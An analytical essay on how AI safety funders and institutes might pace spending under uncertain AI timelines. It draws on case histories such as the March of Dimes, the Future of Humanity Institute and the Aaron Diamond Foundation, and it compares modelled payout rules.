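The larger problem is that the study covers too little time. The researchers had filings from 1,087 recipients for the year before the gift but from only 512 for two years after it. An organization that spreads a gift over five years won't face the drop in funding until the sixth. The report itself warns, as quoted in Fortune (2025), that it could take decades to understand the full effects. Most recipients reported handling the early years well, but the study doesn't yet cover how they cope once the money is gone.

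### How far this applies to AI research groups

Scott's gifts were large, though smaller than Buterin's. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget in the previous year. The median recipient had a budget of $7 million and 50 staff. Only 8% of the respondents, about 65, described themselves as research organizations.

The size of the gift relative to the budget largely determines how much an organization has to cut when the money runs out. If an organization with a $7 million budget spends a $5 million gift evenly over three years, its spending rises to about $8.7 million and then has to fall by 19%, which is painful but survivable. If an AI safety group with a $4 million budget spends a $40 million gift evenly over four years, its spending rises to $14 million and then has to fall by 71%. Nothing in the Scott study suggests that a group can survive a cut that large.

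The study therefore applies best to gifts like the $10 million that Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI in 2026, which was about 125% of a year's budget. But AI safety groups are more at risk of losing their other funders than the typical Scott recipient, because many depend on two or three, who all hear about a windfall and may decide that the group no longer needs them. Although Smith Arrillaga and colleagues cite a five-year analysis of similar gifts from the Ballmer Group, another large donor, which found that recipients mostly didn't have trouble raising money afterward, losing one funder matters much more in a field with so few.

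The group with $40 million can make its cliff smaller by growing only as much as other donors could later support. If its director thinks they would eventually pay for an extra $3 million a year, the group can add permanent staff at $3 million a year, which uses $12 million of the gift over four years. It can spend the other $28 million on expenses that end on their own, such as computing time for a large experiment, two-year fellowships, or grants to other groups.

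Grants to others may also do more good than further growth. When η = 1, the good done by the next dollar is inversely proportional to a group's budget. Once this group has grown to $7 million, its next dollar does 57% as much good as a dollar given to an equally good group that still has $4 million. The director may reasonably doubt that the other groups are equally good, but should be suspicious of that doubt because nearly every director has it.

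A group that expects transformative AI by 2030 might deliberately spend most of the $40 million on researchers now, accepting that it will shrink or close in four years if AI comes later. This plan is defensible as long as the group sets aside enough for severance and tells staff before they take the job that the funding is temporary.

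## When institutions outlive their purpose or close on time

An institution has outlived its relevance when its people and knowledge can no longer do much about the problem it exists to address. An AI safety group could reach that point with twenty years of funding left and nothing worth spending it on. A group that spends a large gift in four years and then closes may still be doing useful work on its last day.

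An institution may lose its purpose because the problem it works on is solved, or because its staff conclude that the problem is hopeless. Governments or companies may take over the work. The problem may also change so much that the staff's skills no longer fit, as could happen to a research group once AI systems do its kind of research better than people can. More money doesn't help in any of these cases unless the institution finds a new purpose. But a group can also lose its funders while its work is still worth paying for, and a host such as a university can close an institute that has both money and good work to do.

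A board can check whether its organization is still relevant by asking whether an informed donor would start it today with the same staff. An organization that has to raise its budget from donors every year gets a rough answer from them, while one with an endowment can avoid the question for decades.

### The March of Dimes after polio

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to defeat polio. The foundation, which later became the March of Dimes, paid for research and patients' care with small gifts from tens of millions of Americans. One of its grantees, Jonas Salk, began developing a vaccine in 1951. According to *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock 2008), the foundation's head, Basil O'Connor, responded by comparing himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car would soon be obsolete. He invited Melvin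 Glasser, a colleague from the Red Cross, to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future.

Glasser commissioned surveys of the public and of the foundation's volunteers, then wrote 28 criteria for a new purpose. He looked for health problems that other national agencies were neglecting, as any donor might, but he also required a problem that threatened people in every region and class, so that the foundation could keep collecting small gifts everywhere. The leaders rejected geriatrics partly because they thought it wouldn't interest the local chapters. *Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025) quotes a 1954 letter in which Glasser wrote that a program needed only a slight promise of an eventual cure, because donors' "fantasy hope" would "take care of the rest".

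In 1958 the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis announced that it would work on birth defects, arthritis and other viral diseases as well as polio. Donations had been falling since the vaccine succeeded in 1955, because the public thought polio was over, and they fell for a decade. They didn't return to their 1954 peak of more than $64 million until the 1980s, when prices were about four times as high. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. Basil O'Connor, the foundation's president, had promised to keep paying for that care, but he ended the program in 1960, while the foundation was still trying to establish a new purpose. If it had decided to close instead, it would have faced the same bills, because its obligations to patients lasted longer than the epidemic.

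Donations rose again in 1965, after the foundation had handed its arthritis work to another charity and concentrated on birth defects. Its experience of funding medical research and organizing volunteers proved useful in the new field. By late 1964 it was supporting 51 centers for treating and studying birth defects, and in 1976 it called for a regional network of intensive care units for newborns in major hospitals. The foundation had preserved its capacity, but its old model fitted the new problem badly. "With polio, there is one virus, and we developed one vaccine," its chief medical officer, Rahul Gupta, said in Associations Now's *Birth Defect Prevention Month Continues Group's Evolution* (2020). The foundation counted more than 600 kinds of birth defect, and its staff knew from the start that they would have to turn away most of the affected children. Dron points out that eliminating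 birth defects proved even harder than eradicating a virus, and that this kept the program going for the long term. People who want an institution to last therefore have a reason to prefer a goal it can't reach.

The foundation relied mostly on each year's donations, so the public could quickly respond to a vague purpose by giving less, and the lost income pushed the foundation to choose a narrower one. With a large endowment, it could have kept its promise to polio patients during the change, but it could also have continued the vague program for much longer.

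### MIRI's change of purpose

MIRI gave up most of its technical alignment research while the problem was still unsolved, because it had concluded that such research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It began scaling back in late 2020 and turned to public advocacy and policy in 2023. It now thinks catastrophe is extremely likely unless governments agree to suspend frontier AI research.

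By December 2025 MIRI had a communications team of about seven, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Its projected 2026 budget included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research money was for governance, and only a little technical alignment work remained.

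The March of Dimes asked its supporters what they would pay for before choosing a purpose, whereas MIRI's reserves let it choose a purpose before finding out whether donors agreed. The reserves mainly let MIRI keep two authors with a long record of thinking about the problem, and preserved their freedom to change their minds. They did less to preserve MIRI's technical research capacity, since its staff was largest in 2020 and it hired new people for both new teams. An informed donor might well have started the new MIRI from scratch, if only because nobody else could have written their book. The large gifts of early 2026 suggest that some donors think so, although they gave after the book had sold well.

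It is harder to tell whether the change did any good. Members of Congress have told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking, but MIRI says it is too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. Others in the field disagree that technical research is hopeless, and much of the money that Coefficient Giving is committing to the field in 2026 is for the kind of work MIRI gave up on. A lot of that research will come too late if MIRI is right. Otherwise, MIRI dismantled an experienced team a few years before the field had the money to make full use of it.

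### The Future of Humanity Institute's closure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 with enough money for three years. It lasted nineteen years and helped make existential risk and AI safety respectable academic subjects. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* shows that in the institute's last years, donors were willing to pay for more work than the university would let it do.

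The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020. Staff had already invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to the account quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, that was how much work it took to receive one small grant after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the first wave of COVID-19, the researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project and wanted to extend it worldwide. A funder offered the money, but the expansion never happened because the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

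By June 2022 the Future of Humanity Institute's headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024, according to its closing statement.

Most of what we know about why the institute closed comes from former staff. The head of the faculty declined to be interviewed, and the university gave Ough only a short statement about reviewing its academic structures. Some of the staff also blamed the institute itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its program for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The institute had not invested enough in university politics, according to its final report, as quoted in the student newspaper Cherwell. In January 2023 an offensive email about race that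 Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him, and in August it concluded that he did not hold racist views. It later told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure and that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional group in the same faculty, was still open in late 2024, so the rules alone can't explain the closure.

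An endowment held by the university wouldn't have helped, because the same faculty would have controlled hiring. Money in a separate charity might have paid for the institute to leave. Senior staff considered leaving Oxford, joining one of its colleges or moving to the physics department, but they valued the university's name and none of the plans worked out. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. For anyone with short timelines, the four years of shrinking were probably a greater loss than the closure. A donor who endows an institute inside a university should also ask who employs the staff and whether those staff can take their grants elsewhere.

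Much of the institute's capacity survived its closure. The Centre for the Governance of AI had already become independent, Toby Ord moved to another part of Oxford, and other former staff work at AI companies and in government. According to the closing statement, leading AI companies, government agencies and specialized research centers now pursue topics that once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department". An institution can outlive its relevance when others take over its work, and that had partly happened here, though it isn't why the institute closed. The closure did remove a place where a few unusual people could work together on questions that no established field yet covered.

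### The Aaron Diamond Foundation's ten years

A founder can prevent a foundation from outliving its purpose by giving it a closing date, but few do. According to the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Considering the Choice to Spend Down is Good for Philanthropy*, the center's first benchmark survey found that fewer than 10% of American family foundations had chosen a limited life, though nearly 20% of the newest had.

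Aaron Diamond made his fortune in New York real estate. In early 1984, a few weeks before he died, he and his wife, Irene, decided that their foundation should spend everything within ten years of starting work, with 40% for medical research, 40% for minority education and 20% for culture. They thought they could probably make a difference if they kept to a few priorities and "really hit hard with the money".

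Aaron and Irene Diamond's plan to close their foundation after ten years nearly failed when he died. Nash (2006), in *The Aaron Diamond Foundation*, recounts that other board members told Vincent McGee, who became the executive director, that they had no intention of keeping to the ten years. Several of them also expected to collect fees from the estate and the foundation. The couple's lawyer had recorded their wishes in a letter, but Irene Diamond still had to spend nearly $20 million of her own money on lawyers and settlements to remove these board members. In 1986 a new board set December 31, 1996, as the foundation's last day.

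The foundation had $150 million when it began choosing grantees in 1986, according to Duke University's *Aaron Diamond Foundation*. By the time it closed, it had given away $220 million, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Aaron Diamond Foundation Unmasks HIV's Weak Spots*. It granted only about 5% of that total in its first two years, with $3.1 million in the 1986 fiscal year and $8.9 million in 1987. Its early medical grants were scattered across heart disease, cancer, Alzheimer's disease and AIDS, with AIDS receiving only $375,000 in 1986 and $1.1 million in 1987. Then Alfred Gellhorn, a medical adviser, persuaded the board that other funders already supported heart disease and cancer research heavily, while money for AIDS research was still scarce.

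In October 1987 New York City's health commissioner, Stephen Joseph, proposed a laboratory for basic research on the AIDS virus. He had been looking for donors for almost a year, and estimated the cost at $5 million to $6 million over three to four years, on top of what the city would provide. In 1989 the Aaron Diamond Foundation gave $11 million to create the Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center, which opened in 1991, according to Rockefeller University (1996).

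A perpetual foundation would have struggled to make that grant. Spending five percent of $150 million a year would have provided $7.5 million, including $3 million for medical research. The $11 million grant would have taken nearly four years of that medical budget, compared with about fifteen months at the ten-year plan's average pace.

The center's scientific director, David Ho, showed in the mid-1990s how HIV replicates in the body. This led him to champion combination drug therapy, which has controlled the infection in patients since 1996, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *David Ho*. The Philanthropy Roundtable also credits the center with identifying a gene mutation that protects people from HIV, and with a project in China that cut transmission from mothers to infants from over 30% to less than 1%. It says unrestricted money let the center move faster than government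 laboratories. But the Roundtable's article is a tribute and doesn't estimate what would have happened without the center. Drug companies and publicly funded researchers did much of the work on combination therapy, so the center deserves only part of the credit for the fall in deaths.

Still, the foundation had a strong reason to hurry. AIDS killed 3,190 people in New York in 1987, a fifth more than the year before, and thousands would have died waiting for a treatment that arrived a year late. McGee thought the deadline also improved the foundation's judgment, because nobody on its staff had to worry about long-term job security.

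The Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center kept operating after its funder closed. It moved from New York University to Rockefeller University in 1996 and to Columbia University in 2020, according to the center's *Our Legacy*. Irene Diamond, who had inherited half the estate, also softened the closure by continuing to give to AIDS work through a smaller fund, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘Vanity Fair’: Irene Diamond’s Gifts* (2000) reported. An AI safety group whose main funder plans to close may not have a second donor like her.

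### Atlantic and Gates

The duty-free shopping entrepreneur Chuck Feeney founded Atlantic Philanthropies, which gave away about $8 billion. He wanted to use his wealth during his lifetime and see what it achieved. Even so, after the board decided in 2002 to spend everything, the foundation took fourteen years, until 2016, to make its last grants and four more to close in 2020.

Research published by Atlantic Philanthropies is less favorable to closing dates than Atlantic's own example might suggest. *Perpetuity or Spend Down* draws on a 2003 Urban Institute survey of 850 private foundations, 70 of which planned a limited life. Those 70 differed little from the others in their attitudes and practices. The decision to close mostly reflected values that donors and trustees already held, and its effects depended on why and how they carried it out. The survey didn't measure how much good the foundations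 did, so it can't show whether faster spending achieved more. But it suggests that a closing date by itself is unlikely to make a board bolder or more focused.

The largest spend-down has barely begun, so nobody can yet evaluate its result. The Gates Foundation (2025) announced in May that it would spend $200 billion over the next twenty years and close in 2045. It hopes that doubling its spending will speed up progress on saving and improving lives. If it spends $10 billion every year, it will have spent about $55 billion by November 2030, when Metaculus forecasters expect general AI, and nearly three-quarters of the money will remain.

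### Deadlines that funders don't choose

All three foundations chose their own closing dates, but an AI safety funder with short timelines is trying to finish before an event whose date nobody knows. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the table shows the chance that transformative AI would arrive before the last grant if a funder started now and took as long as each foundation did.

| Spending period | Median wait of 4 years | 12 years | 24 years |
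|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Diamond, 10 years | 82% | 44% | 25% |
| Atlantic, 14 years | 91% | 55% | 33% |
| Gates, 20 years | 97% | 69% | 44% |

The Aaron Diamond Foundation's money would still have been useful in 1997, when people were dying of AIDS and the center had more research to do. A late grant would have lost only some of its value. The same is true of grants for vaccines and most other things the Gates Foundation funds. By contrast, if money becomes worthless once transformative AI arrives, a funder loses the value of everything it hasn't spent by then.

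These foundations are also unusually successful or famous. Duke would have been less likely to write a teaching case about a foundation that spent $220 million in ten years on laboratories that found nothing. The Diamonds' success shows that a fast spend-down can work, but not how often it does.

The history of their AIDS center is more useful as a guide to timing. More than three years passed between Joseph's proposal and the opening, and the best-known results came about seven or eight years after the proposal. On that schedule, a safety laboratory proposed at the end of 2026 would open in 2030 and publish its main results around 2034. An AI safety funder can shorten the time before opening by deciding faster, as Coefficient Giving now does, but the research itself may be harder to speed up.

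## Spending rules compared on one organization

Suppose a safety research institute has $100 million, earns 5% a year after inflation and expects no other income. Its board is choosing among three rules. It can spend 5% a year forever. It can spend $22.6 million a year, which by the exhaustion formula uses up everything in five years. Or it can spend 20% of whatever remains, so spending starts at $20 million a year and falls by about 14% a year without ever reaching zero.

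| Money spent before transformative AI arrives | After 3 years | After 7 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% forever | $15 million | $35 million | $100 million |
| Level spending for five years | $68 million | $113 million | $113 million |
| 20% of the remaining balance | $48 million | $87 million | $127 million |

### Scoring the three rules

Total spending is a poor measure of what the money achieves, because a team with four times the budget rarely does four times as much good. A simple correction is to value each year's spending by its square root, so that four times the money does twice the good. This corresponds to η = 0.5 in the payout formulas. Cook and Corlouer used a power of 0.3 for research and gave a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.6, so the square root, a power of 0.5, is near the top of their range.

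Let x(t) be the yearly spending in millions of dollars at time t, and let T be the year in which transformative AI arrives. Spending after that counts for nothing, so the value of a rule is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ √x(t) dt

Under the 5% rule, V(T) = √5 × T. Under the five-year rule, V(T) = √22.6 × T until year five, when it stops growing. Under the 20% rule, spending at time t is 20e^(−0.15t), so V(T) = √20 × (1 − e^(−0.075T))/0.075.

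The board then multiplies each value by the probability of that arrival date and adds up the results. If it gives the three dates probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the 20% rule scores 0.4 × 12.0 + 0.3 × 24.4 + 0.3 × 46.3, or 26.0.

| Rule | Value if AI arrives after 3 years | 7 years | 20 years | Score at 40%, 30%, 30% | Score at 80%, 10%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% forever | 6.7 | 15.7 | 44.7 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
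| Level spending for five years | 14.3 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| 20% of the remaining balance | 12.0 | 24.4 | 46.3 | 26.0 | 16.7 |

The 20% rule beats the 5% rule on all three dates, so no set of probabilities for these dates makes the endowment the better choice. The endowment would score higher than the 20% rule only if transformative AI took more than about 21 years to arrive. The five-year rule does best if AI arrives in just under seven years or less. For it to score highest overall, the board would have to put the chance of arrival at the three-year date above about 84% and split the rest evenly between the two later dates. A board that sure of an early date should consider spending even faster. Level spending for three years, at $35.9 million a year, scores 18.0 whatever the probabilities, which beats all three rules in the last column.

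The exact percentage matters much less than the choice between these kinds of rule. With the first set of probabilities, spending 15% of the balance scores 25.9 and spending 25% scores 25.7. The dates and probabilities are invented for illustration, and the comparison omits several factors that could reverse the ranking.

### What could reverse the ranking

Money may still be of some use after transformative AI arrives. Suppose the institute spreads its remaining money evenly over the five years after arrival. The 5% rule always leaves $100 million, while the 20% rule leaves $64 million if AI arrives after three years and only $5 million if it arrives after twenty. With the first set of probabilities, the 5% rule does better if a year of work after arrival counts for at least a little more than half as much as a year before it.

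The scores also assume that the institute can spend $20 million usefully in its first year. If it spends $5 million now and can grow by no more than 50% a year, it can spend only about $24 million in the first three years under any rule. The value of fast spending when AI comes early then drops to 8.3, not far above 6.7 for the 5% rule.

Shrinking also does harm, because people leave. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied university labs that had won renewal of their main grant from the US National Institutes of Health but got the money more than 30 days late. In labs with only one such grant, staff became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. About half of those who lost work because of the gap seem to have left the country for good.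 The harm was mostly to students and postdocs, and gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. In labs with several of these grants, staff fared no worse than staff in similar labs whose money arrived on time.

A planned cut with a year's notice should do less harm than an unexpected late payment, so these figures don't apply directly here. But the 20% rule requires a cut every year. If those cuts made the staff 20% less productive, the rule would lose its entire advantage over the 5% rule.

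The prospect of later donations strengthens the case for spending early. If the institute could count on new gifts of $5 million a year from year five, the five-year rule would match the 20% rule at 31.4, because the gifts would arrive just as its own money ran out. With $10 million a year, the five-year rule would exceed the 20% rule, 36.1 to 35.2. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* describes a couple who made a similar bet with their household savings. They had given away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on savings to donate 81%, partly because they expected people who had made money in the AI boom to give more soon and wanted organizations to be ready. If the institute followed the five-year rule and the gifts didn't arrive, it would have to close in year five.

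### Mixed designs

Boards can also combine the rules. The table scores five mixed designs on the same institute.

| Design | Score at 40%, 30%, 30% | Score at 80%, 10%, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling five-year runway | 25.9 | 17.0 |
| $40 million core, $60 million spent over five years | 23.8 | 15.8 |
| 20% of a three-year average balance | 25.5 | 17.1 |
| $20 million milestone reserve, released a year before arrival | 27.2 | 17.9 |
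| The same reserve, never released in time | 23.3 | 14.9 |
| Five-year pace, with a review after three years | 25.8 | 18.1 |

Under a rolling runway, the institute continually recalculates its spending so that its current balance would last another five years. With no other income, this comes to 22.6% of the balance every year, so it is equivalent to a fixed-percentage rule. A ten-year runway means spending 12.7%, and a two-year runway 53%. The rolling rule is more useful when gifts arrive. A $10 million gift raises yearly spending by about $2.3 million, and the board doesn't have to debate whether to save or spend it.

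With a core reserve, the institute treats $40 million as a small permanent endowment and spends the other $60 million over five years. It spends $15.6 million a year at first and $2 million a year after that. This design scores worse than the plain 20% rule because the core funds little work in the early years and spending drops steeply in year five. The scores leave out its advantage, which is that the institute never closes. If AI is late, a few experienced people are still there to rebuild around. The labs with several grants in Tham and colleagues' study suggest that even a modest cushion can keep a team together, though this core pays for only two people, who hardly make up a team.

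### Smoothing

University endowments mostly smooth their payouts so that a bad year in the markets doesn't force sudden cuts. The University of Pennsylvania's *1605 Spending Rule* gives this as the purpose of its formula. *The Interaction of Spending Policies, Asset Allocation Strategies, and Investment Performance* (Brown and Tiu, 2013) covers more than 800 endowments between 2003 and 2011. In roughly three-quarters of cases, the university spent a fixed percentage of the endowment's average value over several past periods. Others used hybrid rules. In 2007, for example, Texas Christian University based half its payout on the previous year's spending plus inflation and half on 5% of the fund's average value over the past four quarters.

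Suppose our institute uses the 5% rule and its investments lose 30%. Without smoothing, its budget falls from $5 million to $3.5 million at once. With a three-year average, it falls to about $4.5 million, then $4 million, then $3.5 million, which gives the director two more years to let people leave on their own. But smoothing also prolongs the decline. Stanford's president warned after the 2008 crash that blindly applying the university's smoothing rule would probably mean more than five years of falling payouts, according to ArtsJournal. *Evaluating Spending Policies in a Low-Return Environment* (Wang, Chapman and colleagues, 2018) reports that keeping payouts between 3% and 7% can make cuts much less likely in the short run than using a moving average.

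Smoothing works less well for a fund that is meant to shrink. The average of the past three years is then always higher than the current balance, so an institute that sets spending at 20% of that average soon spends about 26% of its current balance each year. It can avoid this by setting a planned balance for each year and smoothing only the difference between the planned and actual balances.

Smoothing also delays the effect of investment gains on spending. Yale University's endowment earned 11.1% in the year to June 2025, and the gain was due to start reaching the university's budget in July 2026. If AI shares doubled the institute's assets in a year, a three-year average would at first reflect only a third of the increase. This delay defeats much of the purpose of holding AI shares as a mission hedge.

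Universities override their spending rules when they have to. Princeton expected to spend more than 6% of its endowment in 2020–21, during the pandemic, and had made similar adjustments after the 2008 crash, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *This Is How Princeton’s Endowment Works*. But much of Princeton's endowment is in investments it can't sell quickly. A safety institute that wants to be able to raise spending suddenly has to keep enough of its money in investments it can sell quickly.

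### A reserve that waits for a milestone

The institute could also hold back $20 million until AI passes a stated milestone and spend the other $80 million under the 20% rule. This resembles the fire alarm in Cook and Corlouer's model. If the milestone comes a year before transformative AI and the institute spends the whole reserve in that year, it scores 27.2, about the same as the 27.3 from the best schedule it could fix in advance without any warning. With six months' warning, the score drops to 26.4, barely above the plain 20% rule.

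If the institute never releases the money in time, it scores 23.3. The one-year version therefore has to work about 70% of the time to match the plain rule. With a $40 million reserve it would have to work 93% of the time, so a board that likes this design should keep the reserve small. A false alarm does less damage, because the early work counts whenever AI arrives. If the institute releases the $20 million by mistake in the first year, it still scores 25.4. The milestone should therefore be one that AI is likely to pass too early rather than too late. *We need unhobbled donors* likewise argues that, for donors in general, giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late.

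The World Bank made the opposite choice with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was supposed to send money to poor countries during outbreaks. Seven conditions had to hold at once before the insurance paid out, including that twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began, according to Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*. The facility's $196 million for COVID-19 became available only in April 2020, when the virus had already taken hold in most countries. Lawrence Summers called the approach "a dumb idea" in an email quoted in Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

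Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, say that triggers for releasing money should be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed on by everyone beforehand. They also warn that people may become more or less willing to declare an emergency if doing so releases money, especially when their own organization would receive some of it. An institute's staff have this conflict because they would spend the reserve. Its board may instead be reluctant to declare an emergency if it has become attached to the endowment.

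AI companies aren't neutral judges of whether AGI has arrived either. Under OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft, Microsoft could lose some of its rights once OpenAI declared AGI. The two companies dropped the clause in April 2026, along with the independent panel that was to confirm the declaration, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch of a new model with "Welcome to the AGI era". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI's launch materials included very high scores in mathematics and hacking but not the results of its own test of economically valuable work. If a charity had promised to release its reserve when OpenAI declared AGI, its board would have had to decide whether Brockman's remark counted as a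 declaration.

A better milestone would be a result that an outside group such as METR measures and publishes, on a test the board names in advance. Tests can become too easy or go out of date, so the board also needs a fallback, such as releasing the money on a fixed date if nobody has run the test for a year. It could also release the reserve in stages, with a quarter at an early milestone and the rest at later ones.

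It is less clear that the institute could use the money. If the milestone came at the end of year two, the institute would have to triple its spending within weeks and keep that up for a year. It couldn't train researchers in that time, but it could rent computing power, extend contracts or make grants to groups that already have staff, especially if it had arranged these beforehand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security measures respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, and that support for innovation be continuous. It also warns that many preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. A milestone reserve therefore suits security and emergency work better than it suits basic research.

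### A dated review

In the last design, the institute spends at the five-year pace and plans to close, but the board meets after three years, when $43 million is left. The institute closes on schedule unless the board explains in writing why it is still worth funding and votes for a slower pace. The score is based on the board switching, if AI hasn't arrived, to spending 20% of the balance each year, starting at $8.6 million.

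This design does better than any other in the table when AI will probably come early, and nearly as well as the plain 20% rule otherwise. The board could get the same score by writing the cut into its original plan, so the review adds value only if the board learns something by then. If it found out at the review whether AI would arrive in year seven or year twenty, and spread its money evenly until that year, the score would rise from 25.8 to 28.3, though real forecasts will never be that good. Cook found that only large changes in a funder's timelines were worth acting on. He also ran a version of his model for teams, which can either build up their abilities or use them on urgent work. In his example, a team that went from near certainty of medium timelines to near certainty of short ones gained 45% by changing its plans to match, and a team that went the other way gained 18%.

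The vote should be hard to skip, because boards change their rules easily. Half of the universities in Brown and Tiu's study changed their spending rule at least once in nine years, and about a quarter did so in an average year, although economic theory suggests they should rarely change it. A review also unsettles the staff. One lab head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had taken another job by the time the lab's money arrived. The institute still has enough money for two years of spending when its board meets, so it can promise everyone at least a year's notice whatever the vote.

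### Why a funder may choose a different rule

Suppose a grantmaker has the same $100 million and follows the 20% rule. It starts with 40 three-year grants of $500,000 a year each. About 13 of them end each year, and the next year's budget of $17.2 million pays for 34, so the grantmaker can replace seven of the 13 without cutting any grant short. If the institute has twenty researchers who cost $1 million a year each, it has to lose about three of them that same year and more than half within five years.

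Returns to extra spending probably also diminish more slowly for the funder, which can add another group when the existing ones can't use more money. The next table replaces the square root with other powers, using the first set of probabilities. It gives each score as a share of the best score in its column.

| Rule | Power of 0.3 | 0.5 (square root) | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% forever | 89% | 80% | 65% |
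| Level spending for five years | 63% | 77% | 99% |
| 20% of the remaining balance | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 0.3, which may fit a single team, the institute would do better with the perpetual 5% rule if constant shrinking reduced its output by just over a tenth. At 0.8, the perpetual rule does far worse than the two faster rules, and the funder can choose between those two. Cook and Corlouer used 0.3 for someone who controls the whole field's budget, so 0.8 is reasonable only for a funder whose grants are a small part of that budget.

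How fast a funder can spend also depends on its grantees. The NIH study suggests that ending a grant does little harm to a group that has other grants, but real harm to one that doesn't. A funder that pays for most of a group's budget is in effect that group's endowment, and should plan those grants as carefully as an institute plans its own payroll, but it can spend the rest of its money much faster.
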